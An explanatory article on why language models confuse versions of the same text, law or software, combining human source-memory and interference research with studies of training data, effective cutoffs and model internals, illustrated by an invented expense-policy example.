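# Source confusion: why language models mix up versions of the same text, law or software

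## What source confusion is and how memory research describes it

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. The collection usually holds many versions of the same thing, such as a statute before and after amendment, the manuals for successive releases of a software library, or several years of one company's rules. Source confusion means recalling a piece of content but attributing it to, or using it for, the wrong version or context. The term comes from the psychology of memory, where it covers cases such as remembering a remark correctly but crediting it to the wrong speaker. In a language model the error can be hard to spot, because the answer is often accurate text from a real document.

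Suppose a company has published two editions of its expense policy. The 2024 edition limits each meal on a business trip to $50. The 2026 edition raises the limit to $75 but otherwise repeats the 2024 wording almost line for line, so the two are near-duplicate versions. An employee back from a trip in March 2026 asks the company's assistant, which runs on a language model, how much of a dinner bill to claim. The assistant answers $50, which is the limit in the 2024 edition.

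Two faults could explain that reply. If the model's training data ended in 2025, it did not include the $75 figure, and the fault is stale knowledge. If the training data contained both editions, and the model can produce $75 when the question is worded differently, the fault is source confusion. In both cases the reply is an anachronistic error, correct for one version but wrong for the version at issue, and the reply alone doesn't show which fault produced it. The difference matters for repair because supplying the 2026 text gives a model with stale knowledge the figure it lacked, whereas a model with source confusion already had the figure and failed to use it. A reply of $60 would be fabrication, since neither edition contains that number.

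The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A fabricated number can match a real one by chance. An answer can also combine the 2026 limit with a rule found only in the 2024 edition, so that each part is real but no edition contains both. It makes sense to classify each part of such an answer separately.

The newest version is not always the right one. If the policy goes by the date of the meal, a dinner eaten in November 2025 and claimed in February 2026 falls under the $50 limit, and $75 is the anachronistic error. The version that applies to a given case is the governing version. A model that had only learned to prefer the latest version would always apply the wrong limit to the November dinner.

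### Where the versions meet

A model draws on two stores of information, its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call the information they hold parametric memory. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) contrasts this with non-parametric knowledge, which a system retrieves from outside sources. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on memory in long-running agents, parametric memory generally stays fixed after training, regardless of the text the model is later given. The context is the text the model has when it answers: its instructions, any documents a search has fetched, and the conversation so far.

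The two editions of the expense policy can conflict within the model's weights, if the training data included both and the employee's question comes with no document. They can conflict within the context, if a search of the company's files returns both editions and the model has to take the right line from the right one. The weights and the context can also conflict with each other. The search may return the 2026 edition when the model learned $50 from years of copies and templates, or it may return a forgotten 2024 file when the model has already learned $75. Always following the context would help with the current file but do harm with the forgotten one.

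### Memories without labels

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is knowing that one has met something before, from source memory, which is knowing where, when or how. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gave the leading account of source memory, the source monitoring framework. In this account, a memory typically carries no label specifying its origin, so people infer the origin from the features that come back with the memory. These features include location, people, colour, emotions and passing thoughts (Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*). Memories of things seen tend to have more perceptual and spatial detail than memories of things imagined, which keep more trace of the mental effort of imagining. Vivid detail therefore makes people more likely to judge that they saw something. But the features of different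 sources overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

An accountant at the invented company who remembers the figure $75 might place it in the 2026 edition because they also remember the email that announced the change. If they don't remember the email, they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the belief that limits usually go up. Most source judgements are quick and rough in this way. People can also reason more slowly. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town. People are more likely to reason this carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

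On this account, the same process produces correct and mistaken attributions, and a mistake can occur simply because the available features don't distinguish the sources. Accordingly, *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* summarises experiments showing that accuracy about sources falls as the possible sources become more alike. The similarity may be perceptual, semantic or conceptual, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, which also reports that poor attention during learning can damage source memory more than recognition of the item itself. Two editions of one policy share their author, layout, subject and nearly all their wording. Little besides the date and the changed figure distinguishes them, so on this account near-duplicate versions should be among the hardest sources to tell apart.

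People find it even harder to identify sources when they are mixed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 participants think up ideas and write a sentence elaborating each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of attributing an idea correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with only the idea, and 86% lower when it had helped with only the sentence. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 95% reduction would take someone who is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) down to about 49%. When the chatbot had helped with both steps, participants attributed ideas more accurately than in the mixed cases, but still less accurately than when they had worked alone. A revised policy that keeps most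 of its old sentences and adds a few new ones is mixed in a somewhat similar way.

Overlap between memories may help people connect related material but make it harder to remember which source a detail came from. *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations* reports an experiment in which people watched pairs of films with one element in common. They were better at linking the elements that had never appeared together when their brain activity for the two films was more alike, and better at remembering which film a detail came from when it was less alike. The analyses rest on 30 and 28 participants, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the framework.

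### Interference and the fan effect

The source monitoring framework describes how people judge the source of content that has already come to mind. An older line of research, on interference, concerns why one piece of content comes to mind and another does not.

Proactive interference occurs when earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. In *Interference theory*, MacLeod traces the first experiments to John Bergström in 1893. Bergström timed people sorting 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card, then moved the piles and timed the people again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept putting cards in the old positions. When the second deck had different words or pictures, the slowdown almost disappeared, so fatigue was not the cause.

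The best-known figures come from Benton Underwood's 1957 reanalysis of many earlier studies in which people learned lists of nonsense syllables and tried to recall the newest list a day later. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned only that list recalled 70–80% of it, while people who had learned twenty lists before it recalled about 20%. For a time many psychologists thought proactive interference was the main cause of forgetting, an account Wixted (2004) calls "theoretically coherent (but ultimately incorrect)". Underwood's numbers are good evidence of how much competition among similar lists can reduce recall, but they are a poor guide to how much everyday forgetting it explains.

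Retroactive interference is the reverse, in which later learning makes it harder to recall what came earlier. In a 1920 experiment that MacLeod describes, Edward Robinson gave 15 people three minutes to study a set of four-digit numbers, then three minutes of another activity before testing them. The activity was studying more four-digit numbers, multiplying four-digit numbers, studying consonants, studying poetry or reading prose, and each person did all five. Only studying more numbers made recall of the original set considerably worse. *Interference and Forgetting*, a reference article, likewise concludes from later work that making the activity more intense but unrelated adds little or no forgetting, while making it more similar increases forgetting.

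A 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood is the closest to the expense policy example. People learned a list of pairs, then a second list that gave the same cues new answers, much as "meal limit" goes first with $50 and then with $75. While people were learning the second list, the experimenters gave them each cue and asked for both answers. With practice, people recalled more of the new answers and fewer of the old ones. Barnes and Underwood thought the tendency to give the old answer had weakened, while the answer itself survived in memory. For the expense policy, this means that learning the new limit well makes errors less likely on a claim from March 2026 but more likely on one from November 2025, when the old limit applied.

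Interference and source confusion are nonetheless different. MacLeod describes a 1940 finding by Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin: as people practised the second list more, their recall of the first list got worse, yet they produced fewer words from the second list by mistake. Source confusion is therefore only one possible result of competition between memories, which can also leave a person with no answer. Surroundings also affect recall. In a 1951 experiment, people who learned two lists in two distinctive rooms recalled the first list better than people who learned both in the same room, presumably because the rooms helped to keep the lists apart.

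The more facts people know about something, the more slowly they respond to any one of them, which is called the fan effect. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes the original experiment. People memorised 26 sentences of the form "A lawyer is in the park", in which each person and each place occurred in one, two or three sentences. They practised until they could recall the sentences perfectly, then judged as fast as they could whether they had studied a given sentence. The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005), a manual for simulating human cognition, reproduces the times. Recognising a studied sentence took 1.111 seconds when its person and place each occurred in only one sentence, and 1.357 seconds when each occurred in three. Rejecting a false combination of person and place took 1.197 seconds in the first case and 1.465 seconds in the second.

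Anderson's explanation is that each concept has a limited amount of activation to spread over the facts linked to it, so each fact gets less when there are more of them. Recognition speed depends on how strong a fact is relative to its rivals. People took longer to recognise a fact they had studied four times if they had studied its rival eight times rather than twice. This result bears on any figure with many more old copies than new ones. False statements can also compete with true ones. When people learned invented statements about famous people, such as that Napoleon Bonaparte was from India, they became slower to confirm real facts they already knew.

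The people in these experiments answered slowly but were seldom wrong. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so competition between two figures would shift the probability of each more than it would delay the answer. Experiments that put several versions in one prompt look for this competition in the model's wrong answers.

### Separating memory from guesswork

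Suppose a person, or a model, assigns 70% of a policy's clauses to the right edition. How much of that is memory? A count of correct attributions mixes item memory, source memory and guessing, as *Does sleep benefit source memory?* complains of much of its own field. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, offered a way to pull them apart. For an item that came from source A, where the only other source is B, the probability of the answer "A" is

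P(say A | item from A) = D·d + D(1−d)·a + (1−D)·b·g

Each term is the probability of one way of reaching the answer "A". A person detects the item, meaning they recognise it as something they have met before, with probability D. If they detect it, they also remember its source with probability d, and then correctly answer "A". If they detect it but don't remember its source, they guess A with probability a. If they don't detect it, which has probability 1−D, they may still guess that it is familiar, with probability b, and then guess that it came from A, with probability g.

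In this example, the item is the $75 clause from the 2026 edition (A), and B is the 2024 edition. The assumed values are D = 0.9 and d = 0.4, so the clause is detected as familiar 90% of the time, and its edition is recalled in 40% of those cases. When the edition is not recalled, the chance of guessing the 2024 edition is 0.7, which makes a = 0.3. We also assume b = 0, so an undetected clause is never attributed to either edition. The probability that the clause is attributed to the wrong edition is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. The table adds a clause from the 2024 edition with the same D and d.

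| Clause comes from | Assigned to 2026 | Assigned to 2024 | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 edition | 52.2% | 37.8% | 10% |
| 2024 edition | 16.2% | 73.8% | 10% |

The example assumes that memory for the two editions is equally good, yet counting correct answers would give 74% for the old edition and 52% for the new one. The whole gap comes from the guessing. A test that used only clauses from 2024 would make this memory look much better than it is.

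Learning only the content better can also increase source confusion. If D rises from 0.9 to 1 while d stays at 0.4, the new clause is attributed to the old edition 42% of the time, because more clauses are recognized and reach the guessing stage. If d rises to 0.8 instead, while D stays at 0.9, the figure drops to 12.6%. More exposure to the words "$75 per meal" helps little unless it also strengthens the link between those words and the 2026 edition.

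Variants of the model remain in use. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* applies a later one that uses the same five letters, on the ground that simpler corrections cannot properly separate guessing from memory. The main objection is to the model's thresholds, which mean that a person either remembers the source or does not, whereas a rival family of theories treats memory as a matter of degree. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) replied to one critic, Kinchla, in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*. They defended their model as a good approximation and also explored a version with a lower threshold. The objection probably has more force for language models, which attach a graded probability to every possible answer. The formula is still useful there as a reminder that a raw score mixes memory with guessing.

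### Knowing, attributing and selecting

The formula suggests two questions about a model and the expense policy, but leaves out a third that matters more in practice. The first, which corresponds to D, is whether the model has learned both versions, so that it can produce $50 and $75 under some wording of the prompt. If it cannot produce $75, its error is stale knowledge, not source confusion. The second, which corresponds to d, is whether it can match each limit to its edition. In an attribution test, the model is shown the clause with the $75 limit and asked which edition it comes from.

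The formula doesn't measure whether a model uses the right version when it answers a question. Employees usually describe an expense, such as a dinner, and ask how much they can claim. They seldom ask which edition a clause belongs to. A selection test similarly gives the model a dated case and checks whether its answer follows the version that governs that case.

A model could pass either test and fail the other. It might assign every clause to the right edition when asked, but still answer $50 by default when the question is about a dinner. A model that always answered $75 would earn full marks on a selection test made up only of 2026 trips, even if it couldn't distinguish the editions. A fair selection test therefore needs cases under each version, including the old ones.

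*Engram Injection* (2026) shows that an engineered system can also find the right fact without reliably finding the right version of it. In its example, a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle, so the correct answer depends on the time the question refers to. The paper tests whether trained memory components can store such facts without the fact or its date appearing as text in the prompt. A bank of separate memory units could pick out the right fact from the meaning of a question, but a single bank did not reliably choose both the fact and the version that applied at a given time.

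### Where the analogy with people is weak

The framework for human source monitoring assumes that people have episodic memory, the memory for particular events. The accountant opened an email on a particular morning and may remember something of that morning along with the figure. A language model has no record of the occasion on which it read something. Training adjusts the same weights over an enormous number of passages, and *Position* describes what builds up as mostly general knowledge and rules. The paper argues that language-model agents lack episodic memory.

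A model can tell that $75 belongs to the 2026 edition only if the training text linked the two, for instance by printing the year near the figure. It has to learn the source like any other fact about the content. A person in doubt can try to think back to the morning of the email, but a model told to think harder can only reason from dates and associations it has learned. The terms "proactive" and "retroactive" also fit models less well, because they presuppose an order of learning, and a training run may present the 2026 edition before the 2024 one or mix copies of both throughout.

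Terms borrowed from memory research can also mislead. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) was an early paper to apply the term "source amnesia" to language models. In its example, LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, described a class of animals called detritivores and, when asked for a citation, supplied a paper that does not exist. This fabrication is a different failure from mixing up two real sources, and the two call for different tests.

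The analogy is closer for the context, where the earlier text is still present. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human source-memory task for six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. The models saw word pairs and had to say whether the experimenters had supplied the second word or the model had made it up. When the question came right after the pair, every model correctly identified all of its own words. When it came after a block of pairs, without feedback, accuracy fell to 38% for the models' own words and was 76% for the supplied ones.

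Given the formula, those two figures suggest a habit of answering "supplied" more than good memory for supplied words. Their average is about 57%, where chance would give 50%. Feedback after each answer brought both figures to about 57%, leaving the average almost unchanged, as one would expect if feedback mainly shifted the guessing. However, the models differed widely, and one began to give systematically reversed answers. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the models made attribution errors even with the whole conversation in view, and in the delayed test their stated confidence did not depend on whether an answer was right.

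## How training mixes versions and what the weights keep of them

Developers usually indicate how current a model's knowledge is by giving a single training cutoff, the date after which they collected no more text. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for xAI's Grok 4.7. Some developers give two dates. Nemotron 3 Ultra's data extends to September 2025 for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue text, and to May 2026 for post-training, the shorter phases that teach it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. DeepSeek, Moonshot and some others state no date in the sources the review examined.

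If a model's training cutoff is June 2026, its training data could include the 2026 edition of the expense policy. The cutoff doesn't show how many copies of the 2024 edition are also in the data, and that number affects which edition's limit the model is likely to give.

### Old copies in new training data

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested which version of a document a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so it is low for text that resembles the training data. They averaged the perplexities for each month after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

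Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The newer RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019.

RedPajama's data is public, so the researchers could search it for the reason. They looked for passages that closely matched a Wikipedia page and assigned each one to the month whose version it most resembled. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a series of large copies of the public web, known as dumps. A dump made in 2023 contains a good deal of older text, including Wikipedia passages dating back to 2016. Excluding Wikipedia's own site does not solve the problem, because other sites copy its pages. The RefinedWeb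 dataset excludes that site, but a model trained only on RefinedWeb still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020.

The other cause is that deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text, misses some copies. The makers of C4, another web dataset, meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. Near-duplicate versions are even harder to catch, because a changed figure or citation number makes two passages different.

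Deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues compared the ordinary Pythia model with one trained on a deduplicated Pile and found that the deduplicated model had an earlier effective cutoff, because removing the extra copies left the old web copies as a larger share of the data. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the number of copies of a version matters, not just its presence.

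Some developers now keep old copies on purpose. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset whose makers remove near-duplicates within each Common Crawl dump but not across dumps. Earlier work had found that removing them across dumps left lower-quality data, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. An outdated policy that stays online for years can therefore enter such a dataset once for every dump that captured it.

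Later models show the same lag. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The models' effective cutoffs ranged from September 2018 to November 2020, although their training data ran up to December 2023.

The same group also tested grammar by giving each model phrases such as "In 2021 there" and checking whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. For the same five models, the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely fell between 2022 and 2024. Across 13 models, this method missed the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Verb tense is therefore the better guide to when data collection stopped. The disagreement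 between the methods also shows that a single set of weights can produce verb tenses that fit 2023 while best predicting Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2018.

News articles lag less, probably because publishers add new ones instead of rewriting old ones. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise at about the date the models' web data ended. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events to find when models' accuracy dropped. Grok 4 stayed accurate until late 2024, in line with the cutoff its developer declared. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a declared cutoff in mid-2024, became much less accurate from September 2023, and when asked, it gave its cutoff as September 2021.

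Several models had two drops. Claude Sonnet 4's came in February 2023 and December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest these may reflect separate phases of training. However, models from nine developers had a drop in February 2023. Something the models share, such as the question set or the amount of news text on the web, seems a likelier explanation than nine matching training schedules. A model that has never read about an event has stale knowledge, so news questions provide little evidence about the mixing of versions.

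Models can also know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The paper notes that the stated date may cover only pretraining, while data collected later from users contains some newer information.

### Why prediction produces a blend

Pretraining does not aim to teach a model to prefer the version in force. If it did, old and new copies would do little harm. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the real text.

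Suppose the training data contains 1,200 pages from the expense policy with the words "Employees may claim up to", followed by a figure. On 900 pages the figure is $50 and on 300 it is $75, and nothing before the figure distinguishes the editions. If the model gives $50 the probability q and $75 the probability 1 − q, its average loss on the figure is

L(q) = −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.75/q + 0.25/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.75. The average loss is therefore lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives 75% to $50 and 25% to $75, the same proportions as the pages. A model that gave 99% to $75, the current limit, would have an average loss of 3.46, and training would push it towards the 75/25 split.

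Labels affect what the model learns only where they appear. Suppose the edition's year appears before the figure on a fifth of the pages from each edition.

| Text before the figure | Pages with $50 | Pages with $75 | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2024 edition" | 180 | 0 | $50, 100% |
| "2026 edition" | 0 | 60 | $75, 100% |
| No label | 720 | 240 | $50, 75%; $75, 25% |

The model can reduce its average loss from 0.56 to 0.45 by learning what the labels mean, so training rewards it for connecting each limit with its edition. But an employee's question that names no edition resembles the bottom row, where the proportions haven't changed. A model trained on these pages could therefore pass an attribution test but fail a selection test. Mentioning March 2026 in the question helps only if the model has also learned to infer the edition from a trip's date.

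Labelling more pages of only the new edition can make things worse. If half of the 2026 pages carried a label, but still only a fifth of the 2024 pages did, 150 pages from 2026 and 720 from 2024 would be unlabelled, and the probability of $50 without a label would rise to 83%. Training on pages that all carry a date or a document identifier is an attempt to avoid this problem.

A system that samples from these probabilities will answer $50 about three times in four. A system that always picks the most probable token will answer $50 every time, so its answers won't show that the weights also hold $75.

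The recorded height of Mount Bartle Frere, Queensland's highest mountain, provides a real example from older models. Many websites list it as 1,622 metres, but a 2016 survey measured 1,611. Given a prompt ending just before the last three digits, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct assigned a probability of 75.3% to "611" and 23.7% to "622". The later GPT-4o assigned 99.3% and 0.7%, and in 500 trials it answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres six times. When the prompt began with the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account", the probability of "622" rose to 67.9%. These figures cannot confirm that the models matched the proportions in their training data, because nobody knows how many training pages gave each height. They do show that the weights can retain an outdated figure that rarely appears in answers until a small change in the prompt makes it likely.

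Controlled training gives a more direct test. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would split the probability evenly between the two. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Making the two solutions equally long removed about half of the shortfall from 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%.

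An outdated edition is more like the consistent false rule than like random errors, because its figures agree with one another and are the same in every copy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect pretraining to filter out old versions. But in another of Krestnikov's experiments, a model of the same size favored the correct solution over a single false rule in 55.6% of cases, and he has no measured explanation for the difference.

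Krestnikov also warns against judging a model by whether it gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. If the pages with wrong answers are split among several figures, the correct figure can be more probable than each of them even when the model has no tendency to favor correct figures over wrong ones. For a spending limit that has changed five times, a model might pass this comparison while still giving most of the probability to outdated figures.

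Models trained on real pretraining data show a similar dependence on frequency. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with each verb tense in samples of OLMo 2's data, and the models' probabilities closely followed the counts. When the data changed between the first and second stages of pretraining, the year implied by verb tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger.

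The 75/25 calculation assumes that the pages are identical up to the figure and that the model fits them exactly. Real pages differ in wording, and a model may learn to predict the figure from those differences. Post-training can also change the probabilities, but it would have to teach the model to choose between versions, because pretraining does not generally favor the one in force.

### Two facts in one set of weights

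A blend of probabilities could come from a single vague memory of the policy. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for evidence that a model stores both of two conflicting facts and can recall either. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that gave a different university or company, with nothing to indicate which was right. They then fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B on this text.

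GPT-2 XL gave an average of 43% to one answer and 41% to the other, and the other three models gave each answer between 34% and 40%. The frequency calculation predicts this near-equal split for two facts that occur equally often. Which answer ranked first often depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five wordings, each answer was the top prediction at least once for 49% of the people with GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% with the other models. A vague memory would not produce two specific answers in this way.

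To find where the conflict arises, Pham and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the next-token prediction they would give at that point. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions became more certain at the same pace up to about layer 40, whether or not the model had learned contradictory biographies. After that, the model that had learned contradictions became less certain, while the one that hadn't continued to settle on one answer. In all four models, the conflict appeared in the last few layers.

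The researchers then tried to change the answers with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Replacing the output of the most influential attention layer switched the model to the other stored answer in 24% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 63% to 73% in the other models. Each attention layer contains heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Amplifying the 30 heads that most favoured the other answer worked better, succeeding in 84% to 99% of cases. For facts about real people and events, the same method succeeded in only 48% to 78% of cases.

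These interventions show that the losing fact is still in the weights and that a modest intervention can make the model produce it. They do not help a model find the governing version, because the experimenters had to choose the answer they wanted before they knew which heads to amplify. The researchers found no sign of a general mechanism for settling conflicts, which would be more useful. Heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts switched the answer in at most 52% of cases for invented people and 29% for real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate pathways carry the competing facts and that the prompt determines which pathway is stronger, though they do not regard their search as conclusive.

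### A record of training order

If a model stores both limits, it might also store something about when it learned them. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about 16,000 well-known people, whose names the researchers replaced with made-up ones so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then asked the model new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each set. Plotted on a suitable plane, the six averages lay along a nearly straight line in the order of training.

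The averages could line up even if individual cases overlapped too much to tell apart, so the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in its training data. It was less accurate on neighbouring sets. The researchers tested several simple explanations, such as larger activations or greater confidence for recent material, and none fully accounted for the effect.

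A set's position on the line reflects the model's exposure to it during training, not when the model first learned it, and may have little to do with publication date. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the most recent end. Training on a set for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that end. If the same held for the expense policy, a 2024 edition that appeared often and late in training would look newer in the activations than a 2026 edition that appeared once.

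The model could also learn to report which training set a name came from. The researchers trained it on two sets in sequence, then fine-tuned it to identify the set. It was right for 79.8% of names it had not seen during fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that the model uses this information when it answers ordinary questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran two further tests that come closer to the problem of versions. In their main experiment, each person belonged to only one set, so the probe could succeed by recognising when the model had learned about that person. But two editions of a policy concern the same company and the same meal limit. To test a similar case, the researchers put every person in both sets, with different questions in each. The probe then identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After further training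 on both sets mixed together, this weak signal disappeared.

Mixed training also reduced the signal in the main experiment, though less severely. After 30 passes over all six sets in random order, accuracy for the first and last sets fell from over 90% to about 63%. When the researchers mixed the sets from the beginning, the probe did no better than chance. A pretraining run that scatters copies of both editions throughout the data is much closer to this last case than to training in six separate stages.

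### Attention heads for particular years

Training order is at best an indirect clue to a version. The year printed next to a fact is a better clue, and models learn to use it. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave three models prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", and similar ones about footballers' teams, chief executives and defence, then traced which components contributed to the answers. In Llama 2 7B, two attention heads appeared in almost every trace for dated facts and in none for timeless facts such as the number of sides of a triangle. The other two models had such heads in different places.

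The researchers tested these "temporal heads" by ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero to see what the model loses without it.

| Model | Dated facts, before and after | Timeless facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The percentages are average probabilities of the correct answer. Scores on general trivia questions also changed little, falling by at most 0.6 points. With the heads removed, the models often gave an answer that was correct for another year, such as a president from a different term. They made this mistake especially often around the years when the office changed hands.

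The effect is selective but modest. The correct answer kept most of its probability after the heads were removed, so they cannot be the only way the models link a year to a fact. Park and colleagues also found backup heads that appeared in a smaller share of the traces. Even before the removal, the models were poor at dated facts, giving the right answer an average probability of 35% at best.

The heads also responded, though more weakly, to a year described in words, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one case, the researchers took a temporal head's output from prompts in which the model handled 2009 correctly and added it to a prompt in which the model wrongly named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president. The answer changed to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president in 2009. The right name was already in the model's weights, but the year in the prompt had too little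 effect on the original answer.

### Why models often ignore what they have stored

A model's weights can hold information about when it learned something and can link facts to particular years, yet models still give outdated answers. Part of the explanation is that researchers can read information from a model's activations that the model itself may not use. A probe learns which pattern to look for from examples with known answers, but ordinary pretraining does not force the rest of the network to rely on that pattern. Relying on it would help only if that reduced the loss. On pages where both limits follow the same unlabelled words, remembering which limit came later in training does not improve the prediction.

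*Engram Injection* gives a small example of a trained memory component that received a time signal but barely used it. The component learned 25 pairs of old and new values and received a clock reading with each question. It scored only 0.38 for preferring the new value at times after the update, and 0.65 for preferring the old value at times before it. If the clock had no effect, the component would choose the new value equally often at both times, and the two scores would add up to 1. They added up to 1.03, so the clock made almost no difference. With 100 pairs, the scores were 0.675 and 0.38. The component chose the new values more often than before, but the sum was still only about 1.06.

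The component could use the clock once training explicitly required the right value for the given time to beat the other by a margin. With 25 pairs, the scores rose to 0.82 and 0.72, in an experiment repeated only twice. With 100 pairs and a tag marking the order of the values, they reached 0.95 and 0.99.

A prompt that states the date may not affect everything a model has learned about time. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with instructions that set the current year somewhere between 1900 and 2250. When asked the year, the model gave the one in its instructions in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, stated the given year every time but adjusted its verb tenses in only 53% of cases, the best result of any model they tested.

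Their experiments suggest a reason. The link between years and verb tenses comes from pretraining and runs through the tokens of the year itself, while the ability to state the current year comes mainly from post-training and has no consistent pathway. Editing the weights could change either one, but no single edit changed both. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model that correctly states today's date will also apply today's rules. The test uses short sentence fragments and some absurd dates, so it doesn't measure how often a model would choose the wrong expense limit.

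The findings conflict less than they first appear to. The temporal heads help when the prompt names a year that the training text linked to the fact. The record of training order is weakest when two versions concern the same subject and the data is mixed, as with two editions of one policy. When a question gives neither a year nor an edition, the model has only a blend of the versions to draw on.

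### What small models can show about large ones

Most of the experiments on model internals used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers added many of the facts by fine-tuning. This gave them control they could not have over a large commercial model. Pham and colleagues knew exactly how often each biography appeared, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues knew the order of every set. Their results show that one network can store two incompatible facts and that training can leave a readable trace of the order of the training data, but they don't show how strong either effect is in the most capable models.

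Fine-tuning on invented facts also differs from pretraining. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, a model read the same few thousand biographies 20 or 40 times, whereas a real policy may appear in hundreds of slightly different forms among trillions of words. Their success rates dropped on real facts, so results from invented facts may not fully apply to facts learned in pretraining. They also concentrated on attention heads and largely did not examine the feed-forward network, the other main component of each layer, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts.

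Cheng and colleagues found that the effective cutoff did not change with model size in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters or in LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion, so the larger models trained on the same data were no more up to date. Krestnikov, however, found a preference for correct solutions over random errors only in the largest of his four main model sizes, so a tendency missing from small models may emerge in larger ones.

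Newer systems can also reason before they answer, which may reveal a conflict between versions that a single prediction would hide. But OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models, mentioned both heights of Mount Bartle Frere and still described the outdated one as official.

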